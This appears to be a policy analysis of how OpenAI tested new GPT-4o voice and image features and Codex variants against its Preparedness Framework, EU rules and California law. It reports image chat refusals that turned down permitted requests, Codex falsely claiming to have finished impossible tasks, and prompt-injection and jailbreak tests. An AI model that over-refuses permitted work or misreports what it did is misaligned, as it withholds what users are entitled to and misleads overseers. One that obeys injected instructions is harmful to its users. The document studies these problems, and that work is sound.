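| Conversation, one week later | 0.82% | 1.78% |
| Audio clip, immediately | 6.08% | 7.82% |
| Audio clip, one week later | −0.72% | 1.19% |

Conversations with GPT-4o shifted participants' opinions 65% as much as conversations with humans did, and its audio clips shifted them 78% as much as human clips. Almost all of these effects had faded a week later. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of speech as Low, using thresholds it had set in advance.

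In the text study, OpenAI compared articles and chats by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers, and measured opinions on issues such as abortion and the minimum wage. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it beat them in three of 12 comparisons, which was enough for a Medium risk rating.

### Did voice add to catastrophic risk?

OpenAI concluded that the voice modality "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". It had direct evidence that GPT-4o was less persuasive than a human speaker. But the two studies can't establish whether speech makes the model more persuasive than text, because they measured different opinions and used different human comparisons. A better test would have presented the same GPT-4o arguments to one group in writing and to another aloud. Red teamers worried that an emotional voice would make false claims more convincing, but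 OpenAI doesn't report testing different styles of speech.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the only category it had tested with speech, so persuasion no longer counted toward its verdicts. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher thought it was reasonable to handle the risk through OpenAI's terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to assess before release.

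In the other three categories, the conclusion depends on an argument that OpenAI didn't spell out. Voice and text come from the same network, so speaking gives the model no new knowledge of viruses or software flaws. Text is also better suited to much dangerous work. Code, for example, is awkward to dictate, and OpenAI left it out of its speech tests because users were unlikely to speak it. In the biology tests, OpenAI also gave some participants a version trained to answer dangerous questions without refusing. If GPT-4o was rated Low under those conditions, it would probably have been rated Low in speech too.

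The argument is weaker for tasks where speech itself is useful. A model that can talk can phone people, and a convincing call may get a password out of an employee or persuade someone to open an account. Hacking contests and text-only autonomy tests don't measure that. In a laboratory, a novice with both hands busy could describe a problem aloud or show it to the model, since the version in the last phase of red teaming also accepted live video. Red teamers found that GPT-4o could sometimes recognize contamination in pictures of bacterial cultures, though it often made mistakes with scientific images. OpenAI's biology study had people answer questions, so it couldn't show whether live spoken help would make an experiment more likely to succeed.

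None of this makes it likely that the ratings were wrong in 2024. GPT-4o failed all 100 autonomy trials, often because of simple mistakes that a voice wouldn't have corrected. But that reason holds only for a weak model, as with image input for GPT-4V. OpenAI was more careful about medicine, where it ran 22 tests in text and wrote that someone still needed to check whether the results carried over to audio.

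The effect of noise on refusals doesn't weaken the verdict either, because OpenAI rated GPT-4o before taking safeguards into account. This effect would matter much more for a voice model that reached High in biology, because the decision to release such a model depends on its safeguards working. OpenAI tested Advanced Voice Mode again in 2026, in connection with GPT-Live.

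## Image generation in GPT-4o (March 2025)

OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator on March 25, 2025, more than ten months after the text version. The addendum it published that day is 11 pages long, plus credits, and is almost all about images. OpenAI addressed catastrophic risk in one footnote, relying on the tests it had run on GPT-4o the year before.

### What was new compared with DALL·E 3

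ChatGPT could already make pictures with DALL·E 3, a separate model. GPT-4 turned the user's request into a more detailed prompt and sent it to DALL·E 3, a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. GPT-4o makes pictures in the same network that handles the conversation, piece by piece, much as it writes a sentence word by word. It can therefore use earlier messages, uploaded photographs and what it learned from text.

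OpenAI concentrated on three new abilities: altering pictures that users upload, making images that look like photographs, and following detailed instructions well enough to produce readable text and instructional diagrams. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), GPT-4o can handle 10 to 20 different objects in one picture, while other systems struggle with five to eight. OpenAI warned that without safety controls the generator could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them, or "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons".

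DALL·E 3 received only text, and OpenAI applied safeguards to that text. ChatGPT rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures, so a request for Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii would instead ask for "a political leader" there. OpenAI also kept lists of blocked terms, but it mentions neither measure among the safeguards for GPT-4o.

### The safety stack

OpenAI can stop a picture at three points:

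1. **Chat refusal.** The chat model reads the request and can decline to start the image generator.
2. **Prompt blocking.** If the chat model does start it, text and image classifiers check the request and any uploaded pictures, and can stop the generator before it makes anything.
3. **Output blocking.** Other programs check the finished picture before the user sees it. One looks for sexual images of children. Another is a model that OpenAI trained to reason about its written content policies, using both text and images.

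OpenAI also tries to stop users it believes are under 18 from making some kinds of images that adults can make. Children under 13 may not use its products.

The chat refusals come from the model's existing safety training, while the checks on prompts and pictures are specific to images.

### What an extra refusal costs

OpenAI tested the safety stack with prompts from three sources. Outside red teamers, some of them from the data company Scale AI, tried by hand to get forbidden images, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. OpenAI also generated thousands of artificial conversations based on its own policies, with and without uploaded images. Finally, it used text prompts meant to resemble real use.

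OpenAI reported two scores for each source. The first, not_unsafe, is the share of cases in which the system didn't produce a forbidden picture. The second, not_overrefuse, is the share in which it didn't refuse a request that OpenAI's policies allow. Higher is better for both. OpenAI measured them first with only the prompt and output filters, then with chat refusals added.

| Source of prompts | not_unsafe, filters only | not_unsafe, with chat refusals | not_overrefuse, filters only | not_overrefuse, with chat refusals |
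|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On prompts from human red teamers, the filters alone let through a forbidden picture in 45 of every 1,000 cases. Adding chat refusals cut this by about a third, to 29, but raised needless refusals from 59 to 144 per 1,000. If both scores cover the same conversations, which OpenAI doesn't specify, the chat refusals turned down about five acceptable requests for each additional forbidden picture they prevented.

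Whether chat refusals are worthwhile depends on the pictures they prevent. Five needless refusals seem acceptable for preventing one sexual deepfake, but perhaps not for preventing a cartoon that is slightly too bloody. On the human red teamers' prompts for erotic content, chat refusals prevented 8 more forbidden pictures per 1,000 and caused 28 more needless refusals. For violent, abusive or hateful pictures, they prevented 38 and caused 122. Most of the needless refusals therefore came from a subject where OpenAI had just relaxed its rules to allow violence in fiction, and hateful symbols in educational or neutral contexts. The chat model may have been stricter than the new image policy, but OpenAI doesn't offer an explanation.

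*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for needless refusals, shows a similar trade-off in five other image generators. Those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. One of the five, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, refused almost no requests of either kind.

On the realistic prompts, chat refusals made little difference to either score. This suggests that they wrongly block mainly borderline requests, which red teamers write much more often than ordinary users do. The safety score was surprisingly low. With all safeguards active, the system produced forbidden images in 68 of every 1,000 cases, more than twice the rate for prompts that red teamers had designed to defeat it. OpenAI drew the realistic prompts from its safety categories and described them as representative of real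 use. It did not say how many prompts it used or explain the low score.

Both measures also depend on OpenAI's policies at the time. A realistic picture of a politician counted as a failure for DALL·E 3 but could count as a success for GPT-4o. A system could therefore get a better safety score than an earlier one because the rules were looser.

### Pictures of people

At launch, OpenAI didn't let users edit realistic pictures of children. To enforce this, it built a classifier that sorts uploaded images into three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. It adapted the classifier from one it had made for Sora, its video generator, and tested it on almost 4,000 images.

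The classifier recognized 97% of the 1,113 realistic pictures of children, with 80% precision, but only 77.6% of the realistic pictures of adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. That is sensible because misclassifying an adult usually blocks an edit, while missing a child could let someone alter that child's photograph. Users could still create realistic pictures of children from a text description, subject to the other rules.

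With GPT-4o, OpenAI allowed pictures of adult public figures unless the person opted out. It still tried to block realistic pictures of public figures who are minors, as well as sexual, hateful or otherwise forbidden pictures of anyone. OpenAI had tried to stop DALL·E 3 from depicting public figures at all. The released version of DALL·E 3 produced none in a test with 500 artificial prompts asking for them, and produced them about 0.7% of the time with 500 harder prompts from early users.

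In an essay quoted by Willison (2025), Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, described the broader change as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* said the change was probably also influenced by competitors such as xAI's Grok 3, which placed almost no limits on images.

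An opt-out protects only people who know about it, and UTS (2025), an Australian university, observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could. The rules also allowed many misleading pictures. In GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*, a reporter worked around a safeguard and, after several edits, got a realistic picture of Donald Trump falling down steps. Such a picture contains no nudity, hatred or serious violence, so a test of whether the system follows OpenAI's rules might well count it as safe. The addendum has no separate score for public figures.

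OpenAI kept DALL·E 3's refusal to imitate living artists, but the refusal evidently didn't cover studios. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* showed popular memes users had redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli.

OpenAI compared GPT-4o with DALL·E 3 in its bias tests. When a prompt described a person without giving their sex or race, such as "a doctor", 79% of GPT-4o's pictures showed men, compared with 86% of DALL·E 3's. White people appeared in 67% of GPT-4o's pictures and 90% of DALL·E 3's. OpenAI also checked whether the models added variety where it would be wrong, such as in a picture of the US founding fathers. GPT-4o got 97% of these cases right, and DALL·E 3 got 92%.

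### Forged documents

An image generator that renders readable text can make menus and posters, but also forged documents. OpenAI considered this risk in 2023, when red teamers tried to make official documents with DALL·E 3 and found that it did so poorly and that other software worked better. GPT-4o renders text much more reliably, so that finding was a poor guide to the new system. However, the addendum includes no test results for forgery.

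In Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025), a reporter used ChatGPT to make a fake receipt with a real coffee chain's logo and a fake document showing that someone had a job at Apple. ChatGPT refused to copy a New Jersey driver's license and offered a generic identity card instead, which looked unconvincing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company monitors the images people make and acts when they break its rules. The researchers and security companies that Axios contacted hadn't yet seen a clear case of fraud with the new tool, which had been out for only about a week.

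Later research suggests the gap extended beyond the addendum. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) includes 669 requests for pictures that would be harmful because of how they would be used, such as false records, fake login screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 refused 3.6% of them and GPT Image 2 refused 5.4%, the highest rate among 11 image generators. Five existing safety detectors, given only the pictures, caught between 1.6% and 44% of a sample that people had judged harmful. A detector that looks for nudity or blood is unlikely to flag a fake invoice.

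These models are newer than GPT-4o, and a convincing document may still fail when someone checks it. Fabricated evidence got the lowest usability score of the five kinds of harmful picture. But the benchmark measures something that OpenAI's tests on erotic and violent pictures could not.

### Footnote 1

OpenAI says in a footnote that the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations" beyond those for GPT-4o. It cites the Preparedness Framework, which has written rules for when a changed model needs new tests, but doesn't specify which rule it applied or why the new feature didn't meet it. OpenAI had given a reason in the GPT-4V footnote.

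OpenAI applied GPT-4o's 2024 verdicts to the image generator, although it had reported no tests for those verdicts in which the model produced an image. Some red teamers did use image output that year, but OpenAI published no results from them on weapons diagrams.

This fits poorly with the main text, where OpenAI names schematics and instructions for weapons as something that the new generator could provide and earlier ones could not. OpenAI did test whether its safeguards would block such images. One of the three subject areas it tested was "instructions for illicit activities", which covers weapons, violent wrongdoing, and crimes such as theft.

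| Subject | Human red-team examples | Automated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | 364 | 927 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful pictures | 1,266 | 1,627 |
| Instructions for illicit activities | 25 | 309 |

On the 25 human examples, OpenAI reported a score of 0.999 for safety and 0.959 for avoiding needless refusals. If each example is simply right or wrong, the nearest possible scores are 1.000 and 0.960, so the system probably produced no forbidden pictures and refused one acceptable request. This is a good result from a small sample. A system that failed 11% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 25. On the automated examples, the safety score with the full stack was 0.977, or about seven forbidden pictures out of 309. OpenAI doesn't reveal how many examples in either set concerned weapons, or how many concerned biological or chemical weapons in particular.

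A larger set wouldn't have settled the matter either, because this test measures how often the safeguards let a forbidden picture through, with an automatic grader deciding what counts as forbidden. The Preparedness tests are supposed to measure what the model could do for someone who gets past the safeguards. For weapons diagrams, that would mean turning off the refusals and filters, asking for pictures of the difficult steps, and having an expert judge whether they were accurate and would help a novice. OpenAI reported no such test in the addendum. It ran one a year later for ChatGPT Images 2.0, and a bioweapons expert judged that a few of the pictures might help a novice.

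The footnote can reasonably be defended for biology. GPT-4o draws with the same network that it writes with, so it can't put a fact it hasn't learned in a diagram. OpenAI had already rated the model's written answers Low risk, even without refusals, so pictures would have had to raise the risk by two levels to block the release, which seems unlikely.

But there are reasons to doubt this defense's assumption that a diagram is no more useful than a written description. People use diagrams to assemble furniture because some instructions are hard to follow in words. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, five raters compared 100 harmful pictures with text versions of the same content and on average judged the pictures more useful for all five kinds of harm, including helping someone carry out a dangerous action. The raters judged by appearance and nobody tried to follow the instructions, so this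 is only weak evidence about weapons.

OpenAI also could not rely on its finding of minimal weapons risk for DALL·E 3, because that finding rested partly on the model's inaccuracy. For example, its cutaway drawing of a munition and its picture of a nerve agent molecule were scientifically wrong. This reason is weaker for a model that can label a diagram correctly and use its knowledge of chemistry while drawing it. The other reasons, refusals and the difficulty of getting materials and equipment, still applied.

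OpenAI's lack of image tests is harder to defend for persuasion, which was still a tracked category in March 2025. GPT-4o was already at borderline Medium, one level below the rating that would have stopped the release. Image generation was plainly relevant to this risk. DALL·E 3's red teamers had made realistic pictures of political events that never happened, and GPT-4o added better photorealism, edits to real photographs and permission to depict politicians. OpenAI could have tested the persuasiveness of pictures as it had tested that of GPT-4o's articles, chats and voice.

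## Written rules on when a changed model needs new tests (2025)

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still in force in March 2025, when the company decided that GPT-4o's image generator needed no new catastrophic-risk tests. Its one short rule on retesting didn't mention new features. Three weeks later, OpenAI replaced the framework with a version that does mention them. The European Union and California have since added legal duties for changed models, but these duties also leave much of the judgment to the developer.

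### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change". It named two cases that would count: a major algorithmic breakthrough, and more than doubling effective compute, a measure of training effort that includes both computing power and the efficiency of the methods used.

Both cases concern how a developer trains a model, but a company can give a model a voice or a web browser without either case applying. The general phrase might cover such features, but the policy didn't require OpenAI to examine a feature's effects before releasing it.

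The April 2025 version applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. OpenAI uses this internal report to explain how its protections reduce a severe risk, and summarizes the test results in a separate Capabilities Report.

| Change | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | Not mentioned | In scope if it is significant and the existing reports no longer reasonably apply |
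| New deployment conditions, such as publishing the model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it | Not mentioned | Same rule as for new features |
| Incremental update | In scope after a non-trivial capability change | In scope if capability rises significantly and unexpectedly |
| Distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) | Not mentioned | Same rule as for incremental updates |
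| Agent | Not mentioned | In scope if it substantially extends what OpenAI's systems can do, even if only staff use it |
| Who settles unclear cases | Not specified | Safety Advisory Group |

If a text model that is below High in biology gains speech, OpenAI has to ask whether speech gives the model a plausible chance of reaching High. If it doesn't, OpenAI can release the feature without new biology tests. If the model is already High, OpenAI has to ask whether its Safeguards Report still holds when people talk to the model. The report might not hold if it relies on tests with typed requests.

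The rule is sensible, because a developer that changes its products every week can't repeat every test each time. But OpenAI has to estimate how much a feature adds to decide whether to measure it. In 2025, it had little past data on which to base that estimate for image or speech output.

Under a footnote, models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses from one that was below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This makes sense for distillation and compression, which usually produce a weaker model, but fine-tuning can make a model better at a particular task.

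The two versions also differ on testing fine-tuned models. In 2023, OpenAI planned to find the worst case by testing models that it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question, without safeguards. The 2025 version calls for testing a model that almost never refuses, but mentions fine-tuning only as an example of how to test when the weights will be made public. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He still welcomed the update overall.

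### From the rule to a published verdict

A model within the policy's scope first goes through automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, as it did under the 2023 version.

The framework contains little about which tests to use. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety policies, made this point in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and directed readers to the system cards instead. When OpenAI adds a new modality such as speech, it could therefore test the model with written questions and still follow the policy.

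OpenAI promises to publish its tests and reasoning for "major deployments", but not to explain why it left a product out of scope. The card for the video generator Sora 2, for example, has no Preparedness section. The policy seems to allow this, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI judged the risk to be negligible or didn't consider it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were also using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing safety results. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it didn't consider the model "frontier".

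The 2025 version also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. Under the old scale, an addendum could have shown that a new feature raised a model from Low to Medium. Now both would appear as "below High", so the rating can stay the same even though the risk has grown.

### Revisions in 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework to connect safeguards in training with those in deployment and better reflect the environments in which models operate. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

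In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another framework, still in preparation, for deciding whether a training run may continue. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December, so the 2025 rule on new features still applies, although products are now much more capable than those it was written for.

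### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The 2023 framework described four levels of persuasion. A Low model was about as persuasive as a poor article, and a Medium one matched ordinary human writing or conversation. A High model could have as much influence as someone who changes a country's politics. A Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The persuasion category also included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or money.

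The 2025 version sets five criteria for a tracked category: a plausible path to harm, a way to measure the ability, a severe outcome, an outcome that was impossible with the tools of 2021, and harm that is immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI wrote that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but it didn't assess persuasion against each one.

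OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it supported state laws on labeling AI-generated content. It would handle the rest through its rules on model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

The criterion that persuasion fails may be the requirement for immediate or irreversible harm, since persuasion often works slowly and most of GPT-4o's effect on opinion had faded within a week. Persuasion probably meets the measurement criterion, because OpenAI had measured GPT-4o's persuasiveness on thousands of people. The anonymous researcher who defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn also considered persuasion a vaguer risk than weapons or cyberattacks, and one that could do good as well as harm. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, had found that conversations with chatbots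 could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but argued that no response by society could cope with a model at the Critical level OpenAI had described in 2023. He thought a company should track such a risk long before it becomes a problem. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI governance at several research institutes, objected that the danger depends on the audience and is greater for children and people under authoritarian governments. Bogen worried about companies downgrading risks just as their models came close to posing them.

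OpenAI's case is reasonable for models as persuasive as those of early 2025, which were roughly as convincing as a person. It is much weaker for the highest level of persuasiveness. A model that could talk almost anyone into anything could get passwords from a power company's staff, so it could cause severe harm by OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI could have taken the less drastic step of moving persuasion to the research categories it created for abilities that don't meet the criteria but deserve further study. It did this with nuclear and radiological risks. Social engineering is now only a small part of one research category, long-range autonomy, which is about models that carry out long plans without human direction.

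### What remains for image, speech and video models

Of the three categories OpenAI still tracks, cybersecurity and self-improvement hardly apply to models that produce only pictures, speech or video, because such models can't run code.

That leaves biological and chemical weapons, where a diagram or a video of a laboratory technique might help a novice. The Preparedness Framework does not cover the risks that most people associate with such models, including fraud, faked events and cloned voices. OpenAI still tests for some of them, but no result would trigger the requirements that come with a High rating.

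### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to OpenAI on persuasion. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, it added a critical level for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, this level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. An image or video model could in principle qualify even if it contained no knowledge of biology.

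After the assessment for a model's first external release, Version 3.0 also requires another for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This requirement lasts until Google retires the model or releases a more capable one. The rule is less specific than OpenAI's because it doesn't single out new features or deployment conditions, but it doesn't require a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

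Google published version 3.1 in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it an improvement but its new governance section thin. Google's staff still decide whether a capability is meaningful, with little outside accountability.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are society-wide harms. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if training took more than 10^25 operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Google have signed.

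The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Under the code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to describe how the company meets its legal duties, gives three examples:

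- further training that materially changes what the model can do
- new uses, or integrations into OpenAI's systems, that materially increase risk
- a serious incident.

If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the code requires the developer to finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change. This requirement is stricter than either company's own policy, but only once the developer accepts that the change undermines its earlier reasoning.

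Developers must also renew the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full assessment with acceptable risks, or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer must also know it well. The newer model then has to meet three conditions:

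1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, behavior, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

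These are the most detailed public conditions for applying an earlier model's safety verdict to a new model. Developers apply them to each risk separately, so a model can count as similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. If a model meets them for a risk, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. The second condition calls for some measurement of the new model. OpenAI's footnotes on GPT-4V and GPT-4o's image generator didn't report any for weapons risks.

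The code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so OpenAI's policies have to cover persuasion again. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It has defined capability levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, so there is no threshold that a new model could cross. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

### California's SB 53

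SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must list the model's languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

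Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize in the report their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The report can be a system card or model card. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

SB 53 requires publication but doesn't prescribe any particular test. The developer assesses the model under its own framework and summarizes the assessment. If that framework doesn't call for new tests after a change, the law doesn't require them either.

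The law doesn't define a substantial modification either, but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under this law, but that document contains no explicit test for a substantial modification. It sets conditions for updating reports under EU rules and adds that releasing an updated model may lead to "lighter-touch" tests. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI has applied its own definition correctly.

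### A text model that learns to draw

Suppose a large developer adds image output to a text model that it already sells in Europe and California. The model is above both legal thresholds for training compute and below the High threshold in biology. The developer has retrained it to generate images but believes that the model's scientific knowledge hasn't changed.

Under OpenAI's framework, image output is a significant new feature, but it requires new tests only if OpenAI thinks it gives the model a plausible chance of reaching the High threshold. OpenAI could skip the tests for a model far below that threshold but should run them for one just below it. If the model were already High, OpenAI would need to reassess its safeguards, because a text filter can't detect a dangerous diagram. Image output would likely matter only in the biology category.

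The case for a new assessment is clearer under Google DeepMind's rule. A text model that gains the ability to produce realistic photographs has a meaningful new capability in the ordinary sense, and the assessment would include manipulation. Google could still argue that "meaningful" refers only to capabilities that matter for severe risks.

Under the EU code, the developer could try to show that the new version is similarly safe to the text-only one. This should be easy for cyberattacks, because the model writes the same code as before. It would be hard for manipulation, since faked photographs are a new way to mislead voters and the first condition rules out new ways for the risk to arise. Biological weapons fall in between, because written benchmarks would probably show no change but can't measure whether a diagram helps a novice. The developer would also need to decide whether image output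 undermined its original explanation of why the risks were acceptable. If it did, the developer would have to do a full assessment before the release.

In California, the developer would probably have to publish a new report. Image output changes a fact that the law requires a report to list, so the modification would be hard to call insubstantial. A short addendum could meet the requirement, and the section on catastrophic risk could summarize the text model's tests if the developer's framework required no others.

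If the developer instead built a separate image generator, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3, training it would probably take too little compute to reach either legal threshold. The developer might then not have to produce an EU Model Report or a Californian transparency report for it, even though users might see the same new button in the same chatbot.

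## Coding agents and other variants of a released model (2025 and 2026)

OpenAI published its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* on May 16, 2025, a month after revising the Preparedness Framework. It covers the launch of Codex, which ran on codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further on real programming tasks. This training changed the network, whereas GPT-4o's voice and image features used the same network as its text. OpenAI also let codex-1 edit files and run commands.

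OpenAI wrote two more Codex addenda that year, for GPT-5-Codex in September and GPT-5.2-Codex in December (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025)). The three documents treat the same risks quite differently.

| Risk | codex-1 (parent: o3) | GPT-5-Codex (parent: GPT-5) | GPT-5.2-Codex (parent: GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content and jailbreaks | Old tests repeated | Newer, harder content test; jailbreak test repeated | Both repeated |
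| Malware requests | Two new tests; refused 97% and 98% | One of the two repeated; refused 100% | Broader test of cyber abuse; slightly below GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Prompt injection | New test; ignored 98% of attacks | Ignored 98% | No test reported |
| False claims of finished work | New test; honest in 85% of cases | No test reported | No test reported |
| Destroying data | Argument from the sandbox | Argument from the sandbox | Tested |
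| Biology | Below High, inherited | High, inherited | High, with four tests |
| Cybersecurity | Below High, inherited | Below High; tested, but no scores | Below High; tested by OpenAI and an outside company |
| Self-improvement | Below High, inherited | Not mentioned | Below High, with four tests |

### Codex on o3

OpenAI didn't intend codex-1 for general chat, but repeated the usual refusal tests because the model could hold a conversation. Codex-1 scored slightly lower than its parent model, o3, in six of 13 categories and the same in the other seven. The largest drop was four percentage points, on one kind of personal data. Since every difference was a drop, the coding training may have weakened the refusals a little. On a standard jailbreak test, codex-1 did about as well as o3.

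The two malware tests were new. One used a large set of artificial requests, and the other used a smaller set written by policy experts. OpenAI expected the existing training to make the model refuse to build a website for selling illegal drugs, but it wrote more detailed rules and training examples for malware. It also wanted to avoid blocking legitimate work that resembles malware, such as programming the core of an operating system. But it published only refusal rates, so the results don't show whether it avoided blocking that work.

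For several risks, OpenAI relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Codex worked in a temporary container on OpenAI's servers, with no internet access while the model was in control, so it couldn't read instructions from a malicious website or send a user's code to an attacker. Attacks could still come from the user's own code or the software that code depended on. OpenAI tested the model against such attacks, including some meant to stop the model working or make it print "HACKED!".

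In early testing, OpenAI also found that Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. Ordinary refusal tests don't measure this problem. OpenAI trained Codex in environments with missing files and other obstacles, and penalized reports that didn't match what it had done. Codex then correctly admitted failure in 85% of artificial test cases, up from 15%.

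OpenAI relied on the o3 card for its assessment of catastrophic risk. It argued that the extra training hadn't substantially changed the model's most advanced abilities, and cited similar scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems. This argument is reasonable for biology, since programming exercises teach a model little about pathogens, but weaker for cybersecurity, because fixing ordinary bugs is different from finding and exploiting security flaws. Moreover, the comparison used the o3 announced in December 2024, while the risk assessment came from a card published in April 2025.

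### Why ChatGPT agent was High and o3 was not

In April 2025, OpenAI rated o3 below High in all three tracked categories. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, a new model in the o3 family, as High in biology. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent could do long research projects, control a web browser, run code and connect to services such as Google Drive.

OpenAI called the agent's High rating a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It explained that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High. Recent improvements might each look minor, but together they could take a model over the threshold.

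The test results support this description. A version of the agent trained not to refuse and given web browsing did no better than earlier models on virology questions. It had the highest score of the models tested on fixing laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found the agent roughly as good as o3 except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. The agent answered four of ten such advanced biology questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This sample was very small, and the comparison favored the agent because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. SecureBio's virologists also found that the agent could handle background research, experimental design and practical advice in a single request.

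Precaution therefore explains most of the difference between the two verdicts. Much of the measured improvement probably came from the new tools, because it appeared mainly where searching helped. OpenAI changed the training and the tools together, so the results don't show how much the training contributed.

Browsing also made the tools harder to test, because a model that can look up an answer may score well without being able to solve the problem. In its hacking contests, OpenAI therefore focused on results without browsing, and found the agent about as good as o3. This made the comparison fairer but left out one of the product's main new features.

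OpenAI's reasoning about small steps also points to a weakness in its conclusion about codex-1 two months earlier. A series of variants can cross a threshold even if each one resembles its parent, so a developer that checks only for resemblance could miss the crossing. Codex-1 was unlikely to cross a biology threshold this way because it had no internet access and its training focused on code. But the comparison would be safer if the developer also checked how close the parent was to the threshold.

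### GPT-5-Codex

GPT-5-Codex inherited its High rating in biology from GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI had given that model the rating in August 2025, citing the same approach as for ChatGPT agent, and it applied the safeguards for both to GPT-5-Codex. As with dots, inheriting the rating carried little risk because it was already High.

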